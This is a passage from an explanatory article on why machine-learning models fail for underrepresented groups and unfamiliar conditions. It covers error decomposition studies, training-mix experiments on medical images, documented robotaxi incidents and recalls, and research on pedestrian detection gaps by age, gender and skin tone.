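In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues use the term underspecification for this problem, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values, among other things. The models scored nearly equally on ordinary tests but performed differently under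 unfamiliar conditions, such as on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who chooses one of these models by its test score is in effect choosing at random how it will behave on the missing cases.

More data of the same kind, however much there is, cannot show whether a network should classify by the bird or by the background. A few dozen pictures of ducks on lawns would at least provide examples that classifying by background gets wrong, but the 56 such pictures in the real dataset did not stop networks from relying on the background.

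### Which errors more data can remove

Chen and colleagues offer a way to separate these causes. They imagine training a model many times on different random samples of the same size. For any case, the "main prediction" is the average output of these models, or the majority vote if the answer is yes or no. The "optimal prediction" is the best anyone could make from the recorded inputs and the person's group. The expected error for group a is then

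error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a.

- N_a is noise, the error that remains even with the optimal prediction.
- B_a is bias, the loss from the difference between the main prediction and the optimal one.
- V_a is variance, the loss from the differences between individual models and the main prediction.

(For yes-or-no answers, noise and variance carry weights that can be negative, because a random deviation sometimes corrects a wrong main prediction.) The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

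|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More examples from the same distribution reduce variance, but group B's 20% error in the blood-test example is all bias, and only a more flexible model can remove it. Measuring another relevant variable can reduce noise, although statisticians traditionally call noise irreducible, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes. It is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them unless it gets extra information or makes more errors than necessary through added bias or variance.

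Differences can also cancel out. Suppose group 0 has 4 points more noise and group 1 has 4 points more variance, so their error rates are equal. With unlimited data, the variance disappears and a 4-point gap opens, though neither group's predictions have got worse.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on American census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. This gap had shrunk by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and by extrapolation it would settle at about 4 points with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and by extrapolation that gap would stay at about 8 points.

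The researchers looked for places where inadequate inputs might explain the remaining gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a far wider gap than in other occupations. The category "executive" may predict men's pay better than women's, in which case recording more specific job categories would help more than collecting data on more people.

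A small group does not always have the highest error. In a second test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data and Hispanic patients only 3.4%, yet error was lowest for Hispanic patients.

### Changing only the mix

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether the training mix causes a gap by varying only the sex ratio in sets of chest X-rays (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*). Each training set had 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. They kept the number of images with each of 14 diseases the same for both sexes. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each network on men and women separately.

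The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex. Replacing half of a group's images with the other sex's therefore didn't measurably reduce performance on that group, while replacing three quarters did. The same pattern appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

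This is good evidence that the mix affects how well a model works for each sex, but it doesn't show that the mix explains the gap between them. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the analysis on both collections with one image per patient, since some patients had more than 100. If the mix were the only cause, the model should always do better on the sex with more training images. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the model did better on men in one collection even when trained only on women. In the other collection, it did better on women.

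One suggested explanation was that breast tissue obscures the lungs, but when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on both. A large gap appeared only in tests on the first collection, whichever collection the model was trained on. Something about those test images or their labels therefore contributes to the gap, and rebalancing the training set would not correct that. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they found signs of many wrong labels, especially in the first collection.

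#### A formula for group size

Rolf and colleagues wanted to predict how much a group gains from its own data and how much from everyone else's. They describe the loss for group g as approximately

σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term is the part that only the group's own examples reduce, and the second is the part that any example reduces. No amount of data removes δ. The researchers estimated the other symbols separately for each group by training many models on different mixes.

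One of their datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, which a model has to classify as benign or malignant. The loss is 1 minus the AUC. For patients aged 55 or over, the estimates are σ = 0.61 and p = 0.20, with τ and δ close to zero. For younger patients they are σ = 0.26, p = 0.13, τ = 0.61 and q = 0.30, again with δ close to zero. Take a training set with 1,000 images of older patients and 3,000 of younger ones. The predicted losses are

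- older patients: 0.61² / 1,000^0.20 = 0.093
- younger patients: 0.26² / 3,000^0.13 + 0.61² / 4,000^0.30 = 0.024 + 0.031 = 0.055.

Now suppose there is money for 1,000 more images:

| Training set | Loss, 55 or over | Loss, under 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older, 3,000 younger | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 older, 3,000 younger | 0.081 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 older, 4,000 younger | 0.093 | 0.052 |

Only images of older patients improve the model's results on older patients, and they improve its results on younger patients too. The gains shrink quickly, however. The model's loss on older patients is inversely proportional to the number of their images raised to the power 0.20, so halving that loss would take 32 times as many images (32^0.20 = 2).

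If groups differ only in size, the formula implies that even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy does best by giving the minority a larger share of the training set than it has of the population, because the first examples of a group reduce loss more than later ones. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data. In the experiments, overall loss changed little over a wide middle range of mixes but rose sharply when older patients fell below 20% of the skin images.

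The estimates are too uncertain for precise planning. Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to recommend a mix of genres for a later training set of 40,000 reviews. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

#### Which cases are missing

A group's share of the data is also a crude measure of what its data contain. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, deleted up to 90% of a disadvantaged group's favourable cases, such as high incomes, from the training data, and separately up to 90% of its unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged. Many methods designed to make classifiers fair became less accurate and less fair as the deletions increased. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the original data was often more accurate and fairer than these methods.

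#### Groups that gain nothing

The most recent work suggests that models need almost no data from some groups to do well on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) started with models that had already learned from a random sample of a dataset. They then trained them further, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples the same. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients with or without their images in this second stage, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none of them in that stage.

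Differences in how the model represented the groups internally were a better predictor of which groups would gain than a group's rarity in the original data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was reliable. Networks turn each input into a list of numbers before they give an answer, and Alloula and colleagues measured how far these lists differed between groups with the same label. They illustrate the idea with a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. A model trained on red digits also works on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task, but a model that has seen only digits below 5 has not learned that 7 is odd.

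They also prove that changing the mix of groups in the training data has a limited effect when a model's internal representations are fixed. If the two groups' representations differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. When the researchers adapted two large pretrained radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

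These results are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. In most of the experiments, the models had already been trained on data from every group before the second stage, so even a group at 0% was not entirely new to them. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects of the mix were up to ten times as strong. They warn that their findings could serve as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups, and that a broad category such as "non-white" may hide differences within it.

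### When more data makes things worse

Rolf and colleagues found a case in which removing training data helped. Of the 16,965 skin images in their full training set, 7,401 came from a single study and showed only benign lesions. When they left that study out of training, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. The formula above cannot represent this result because it assumes that an extra example never does harm.

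Adding a data source can create a spurious correlation that neither source had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital collection with models trained on the same images plus those from a second. They tested both models on both collections and recorded accuracy in the worst of four groups, patients with and without the disease in each collection. Across four collections and nine diagnostic labels, adding the second source lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that source. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, it fell in 51%.

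Their explanation is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A model trained on both can lower its average loss by identifying an image's source and predicting pneumonia more readily for the first hospital. It then misses sick patients at the second and raises false alarms at the first. The hospital is easy to identify, since an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of the image was enough to tell the collections apart with 99.6% accuracy in two pairs. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

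Some of the decline may occur simply because adding many healthy patients makes a disease rarer in the training data, and a model that follows the new frequency will predict it less often everywhere. For pneumonia, the models were already very bad at the hardest group, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16%. Removing healthy patients until both hospitals had the same disease rate improved 45 of the 47 cases, but the combined data then beat a single hospital's data in only 33.

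Whether more data helps also depends on where it comes from. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They measured how similar two hospitals were by training a classifier to tell their patients apart. For one hospital, a model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

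The classifier's score was a significant but weak predictor of how well a model would transfer between hospitals, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in patients' age, sex and race were not significant predictors. Results also depended on the type of model. For a neural network at another hospital, data from even the three least similar sources helped slightly.

Better overall performance did not always help the worst-served patients. At the hospital where the AUC rose to 0.855, adding data from the similar hospitals reduced accuracy for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83%. Each test set had only 400 patients, so the smallest groups may have contained very few people, and these large changes could be partly due to chance.

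## Where have self-driving cars failed in conditions they were not prepared for?

A situation can be missing from a self-driving car's training data because it is rare. If a situation occurs on average once in a million miles, and occurrences are independent, the number of examples in a log of m million miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that the log contains none is e^(−m).

| Miles in the log | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
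|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 million | 2 | 13.5% |
| 5 million | 5 | 0.7% |

Even the two examples expected in a two-million-mile log would not help much, since networks whose training data included 56 pictures of waterbirds on land still misclassified new ones.

A large fleet drives enough miles to meet the same situation every week. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in October 2025 that the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, were covering about two million miles a week. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If the average trip is five miles, that is more than 2.5 million miles a week.

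There are also many kinds of rare situation. If 1,000 kinds each arise once in a million miles on average, a two-million-mile log will probably contain no examples of about 135 of them. A fleet driving two million miles a week would then encounter situations of those missing kinds about 270 times a week in total.

Floods, dust storms and roadworks come in clusters, so the assumption that they occur independently is often wrong. Even a long log recorded in a dry season may contain no floods, and when a flood comes, many cars running the same software may drive into it on the same day.

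Companies use their fleets to find conditions their cars were not prepared for. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which engineers look for errors in recordings from cars on the road, send those recordings to annotators, retrain the model and install the new version in the cars. Waymo uses a second model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of recordings and replays the flagged scenes in a simulator. This cycle can correct an error only after a car has made it. Developers can also simulate dangers their cars have not yet met, such as intense glare or heavy fog, but only if they think of them.

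### Parts that can fail

Missing training data is only one reason a self-driving car might fail in an unusual situation. Typically, a perception stage detects and classifies objects, a prediction stage forecasts how they will move, and a planning stage chooses the car's path and speed. Developers train perception and prediction largely on recorded data, while planning may combine learned behaviour with priorities that engineers wrote by hand. Many systems also use a detailed map, and robotaxi companies employ people who advise the cars remotely. Official investigations often identify which part failed, but that alone doesn't show that different training data would have prevented the failure.

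### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path.

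Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a danger, to avoid hard stops for false alarms. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, so 0.2 seconds remained after the delay.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the scene.

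More training images of people pushing bicycles might have given the software a stable classification, but nobody tested this. Discarding the earlier positions and delaying the response by one second were design choices, and they would still have been dangerous with any other object that was hard to classify. The omission of pedestrians away from crossings resembles a gap in training data, but it came from the engineers' assumptions.

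### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco encountered a much rarer situation. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. The software had also failed to keep track of the woman's legs, although a side camera showed them. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others. Because the software misclassified this one, the car tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)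 suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them still after a crash like this one.

Few driving logs can contain a person trapped under the car, and no company could responsibly stage such an accident on a public road. A lack of examples is therefore a plausible cause of the perception error, though Exponent did not test this by retraining the software. Even without such recordings, Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a rule that kept the car still after any collision that might involve a pedestrian, whether or not the software could locate her.

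### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a stage that can lead to a recall. It is examining whether the software can detect when its cameras' view is obscured and warn the driver in time.

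Tesla had collected recordings from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, and these must include a great deal of glare and fog. But if a camera can't make out a pedestrian through the glare, another billion miles from the same camera may not help. In the error formula by Chen and colleagues, that error is noise, and reducing it takes another input, such as radar. NHTSA has not published a finding on whether the sensors, the training data or the warning system caused these crashes.

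### School buses

Most of the recent official records concern Waymo, which runs a large driverless fleet. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. Given the fleet's mileage, the agency thought other incidents were likely. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road.

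Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly conclude that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was blocking it, and the car would move off to get out of the way. Waymo's explanation in the report does not involve a lack of examples of school buses, which are common.

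The priority feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The planning stage takes the predictions as its input, so Waymo's new prediction method had in effect created a distribution shift inside the software, which can happen even if nothing on the road has changed.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions to NHTSA. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the software changes were sufficient and declined Texas officials' request to suspend its service in school districts. The Robot Report quotes a letter in which the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

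A case in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall, had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A Waymo travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

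The software had behaved cautiously, and a person answered its question incorrectly. Better training might have made the question unnecessary, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The incident happened in daylight and in clear, dry weather, so unfamiliar visibility does not explain it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the recall update, and that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

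Neither figure is a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the update had lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become less frequent per mile. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of violations, particularly over months that include the school holidays. Still, Waymo meant the update to stop the behaviour, and many later incidents would show that the company had misunderstood the problem or corrected only one of several causes.

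### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after testing on California highways for years, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The following spring its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology:

- On 11 April one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five cars did the same. The authorities had planned these closures in advance.
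- On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The groups of five and seven show that such failures are far from independent. If the software mishandles a closure, every car that arrives there can fail in the same way.

Waymo said that, depending on the circumstances, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error, while the second is a perception error that could well reflect a shortage of suitable training examples. Waymo did not state how many of the 13 cars failed for each reason.

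The map may also have contributed, since it records the road at an earlier date and a lane can close after the data is collected. Waymo's remedy addressed all of these possible causes. The company improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved how it identifies planned roadworks in advance and expanded remote help. These changes were sensible, but because Waymo made them together, it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

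The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022, so Waymo did not trace this problem to a single release, although it had done so for the school bus problem. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* quotes a company statement that it had "identified an area of improvement". Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter gives these dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and describes an officer swerving in front of the car on Interstate 280 to make it slow down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. In a statement quoted in *DMV Grounds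 Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, it called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated incursions despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving in its other cities while it reviewed the cars' performance. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had issued two further recalls of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

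Roadworks are hard to train for because each site has a different layout of cones, signs and workers, so a model trained on hundreds of closures can still encounter one that looks different. The November incidents could have arisen from such an unfamiliar layout, from the same planning priorities as in May, or from a closure missing from the map. The DMV's statement does not distinguish between these explanations.

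### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

The software detected the water, so the usual explanation, that the system was trained on too few examples to recognise the hazard, does not fit. The software may have underestimated the depth, or its planning stage may have treated deep water as something to cross slowly. More training images labelled "flood" would fix neither problem unless they also trained the software to distinguish which floods a car can cross.

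As an interim measure, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from roads with a higher flood risk. On 18 November, it suspended all Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports.

### Where the public record stops

None of these official findings covers the training data. Waymo's three recall filings on school buses, construction zones and floods describe the cars' behaviour, the sequence of events and the remedy, but the field for describing the cause is empty in all three. Waymo did not publish how many school buses, lane closures or floods its training recordings contained, or whether it retrained a model on more of them and measured the difference.

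For the chest X-ray models in the previous section, researchers could change the share of women in the training data while holding everything else fixed, but outside researchers cannot run that kind of experiment on a robotaxi company's software. Missing training examples plausibly contributed to some of these failures, especially in the construction zones that Waymo's software did not recognise. Waymo's own explanation of the school bus failures suggests that they came from an interaction between prediction and planning instead.

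### Comparisons with human drivers

A list of failures can make robotaxis seem more dangerous than they are, since people also drive into floods and pass stopped school buses. Waymo reported to NHTSA that on 23 January 2026 one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and that the child had minor injuries. Waymo claimed that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation. Crash rates are better evidence than a single collision of how robotaxis compare with human drivers.

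*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed comparison. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported under a federal order by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They limited the comparison to surface streets and adjusted it for crashes that people do not report to the police.

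Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 39% to 99%. More recently, Waymo has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Potter reports these figures without giving a method. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 92%.

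Waymo's cars also led to fewer insurance claims than human drivers would have. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large against people driving recent models, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so old cars without modern safety equipment explain little of the difference.

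Waymo employees took part in both studies, though anyone can inspect the federal crash reports. The results also depend on the adjustment for unreported human crashes, since a larger adjustment makes Waymo look better. These are fair criticisms, but the adjustment would have to be very far off to account for a gap of 80% or 90%.

A more serious limitation is that Waymo chooses when and where its cars drive. If it withdraws them during a flood while people keep driving, the human rate includes driving in the flood and Waymo's does not. Comparing the two within the same city does not remove this selection bias. Results from surface streets also don't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where the DMV found a hazard.

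Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. They would include neither the 12 school-bus citations in the December recall nor the November closures on Route 101.

An excellent average can even conceal a high risk in rare conditions, as the invented pedestrian detector showed on a smaller scale. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles in all conditions. A robotaxi has 0.5 in familiar conditions, which make up 99.9% of its miles, and 30 in the remaining 0.1%. Its overall rate is

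0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 30 = 0.53,

which is 82% below the human rate. Yet in the unfamiliar conditions its crash rate is ten times as high as a human driver's. Both the published crash comparisons and the recalls could therefore be accurate descriptions of the same fleet.

Evidence about deaths takes longer to collect. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was below the human rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance. At two million miles a week, a fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive that far. Companies update their software many times in such a period, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the cars on the road after it.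 For example, Waymo's release of August 2025 changed how its cars behaved around school buses within weeks.

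## Are some pedestrians detected less reliably than others?

Waymo's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is an average over everyone its cars passed, so it could hide a higher risk for children or any other group the software detects poorly. Because outside researchers cannot test Waymo's software, they study detectors that anyone can download. They label the people in street photographs by age, gender or skin tone, run the detector, and calculate the miss rate for each group.

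A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Researchers compare this box with one that an annotator drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Most studies count the person as detected if this overlap is at least 50%. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but lies 20 pixels to one side. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, an overlap of 67%, so the person counts as detected but would count as missed if the limit were 75%.

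### Children and women

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) analysed the published results of 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs containing 589 labelled people, 7% of them children. Of these methods, 27 missed a larger share of children than of adults, including the 24 most accurate. For those 24, the gap averaged 7 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was about 1.4 times that for adults. Twenty-four of the 33 methods missed a larger share of women than of men, but the average gap was only 1 percentage point and was not statistically significant.

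The agreement among 24 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same 40 or so children. If a few of those children were crouching or half hidden, most methods would miss the same ones. The photographs were also not taken from cars, and only two of the 33 methods used deep neural networks.

A larger study used newer detectors and driving footage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of European and American street scenes. The final version of their paper gives these average miss rates, in per cent:

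| | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75 | 18.80 | 37.72 |
| Children | 43.89 | 41.25 | 63.20 |
| Men | 20.32 | 17.24 | 33.20 |
| Women | 21.52 | 17.32 | 36.57 |
| Lighter skin | 30.15 | 27.31 | 47.17 |
| Darker skin | 29.71 | 27.16 | 44.01 |

The gap between children and adults was 20.14 percentage points. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection, so it does not depend on one set of photographs. Its size varied a great deal between detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate, while PRNet missed 45% and 61%. The night figure for children is less certain than the others because only about 70 of the labelled children appeared in night images.

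Across all images, the gap of 1.19 points between women and men was not significant. There was almost no gap by day, but at night the detectors missed women more often than men, by 3.37 points, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Clothing or distance from the camera might explain this, but the study did not examine either as a cause of the gender gap.

### Skin tone

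People often claim that self-driving cars are more likely to overlook someone with dark skin. Much of the press coverage goes back to two academic studies, neither of which tested a self-driving car.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors trained on COCO, the general collection of everyday photographs. The test images came from BDD100K, a collection of American driving images. They grouped the people in these images as lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) or darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms.

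When a detection needed an overlap of 75%, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At an overlap of 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around the darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box could still matter, because a car may use it to estimate where a person is.

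Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain, because the test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers cautiously calculated that a sample of that size measures a detector's score only to within 17 percentage points, more than the 11-point gap. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

The labels also cover only some of the pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues left out everyone whose box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, because annotators could not judge skin tone reliably in smaller pictures. The annotators agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 of the 4,979 larger boxes in the training images. A person whose skin tone is hidden by deep shadow belongs to neither group, yet the low contrast might also make that person hard to detect.

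The researchers ruled out some possible causes. The gap remained when they excluded partly hidden people and when they looked only at daytime images. At night, detection scores were higher for the darker-skinned group, but that group contained just 15 people.

BDD100K's training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. This imbalance can't explain the 11-point gap, because the eight detectors had not trained on those images. A detector trained on them showed a smaller gap at the strict limit, scoring 59.8 for lighter-skinned people and 53.5 for darker-skinned people. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in its training, the scores rose to 63.4 and 58.3. The gap narrowed by only about a point, so the imbalance in weight explains little of it. But reweighting adds no new examples, and a more varied set of darker-skinned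 people might have helped more.

*ICON²* (2023) argues more broadly that the field lacks a consistent way to separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other differences between scenes.

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues brought the claim new publicity in August 2023. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported a 7.5% difference in accuracy and attributed it to training images that show more people with light skin. In the paper's final version, lighter-skinned people were missed slightly more often, but the average gap of 0.44 points is not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed significantly more lighter-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 points.

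Li and colleagues' final results conflict less with those of Wilson and colleagues than the headlines suggest. Li and colleagues required an overlap of only 50%, and at that threshold Wilson and colleagues found almost no gap either. The samples also differed. Li and colleagues probably used the same people who appear in the earlier study's training images, since the counts of lighter- and darker-skinned people are identical (2,724 and 789). Wilson and colleagues took their main results from a separate, much smaller set.

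Some researchers still claim more than the evidence supports. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wilson and colleagues found precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. Wilson and colleagues found the 2.8-point gap for all lighting conditions combined, and at night precision was higher for darker-skinned people.

The published tests therefore give little reason to think that research detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. They can't settle the question for commercial cars because companies do not publish their models or training data, as Georgia Tech noted in its account of the 2019 study.

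### Too rare or too small?

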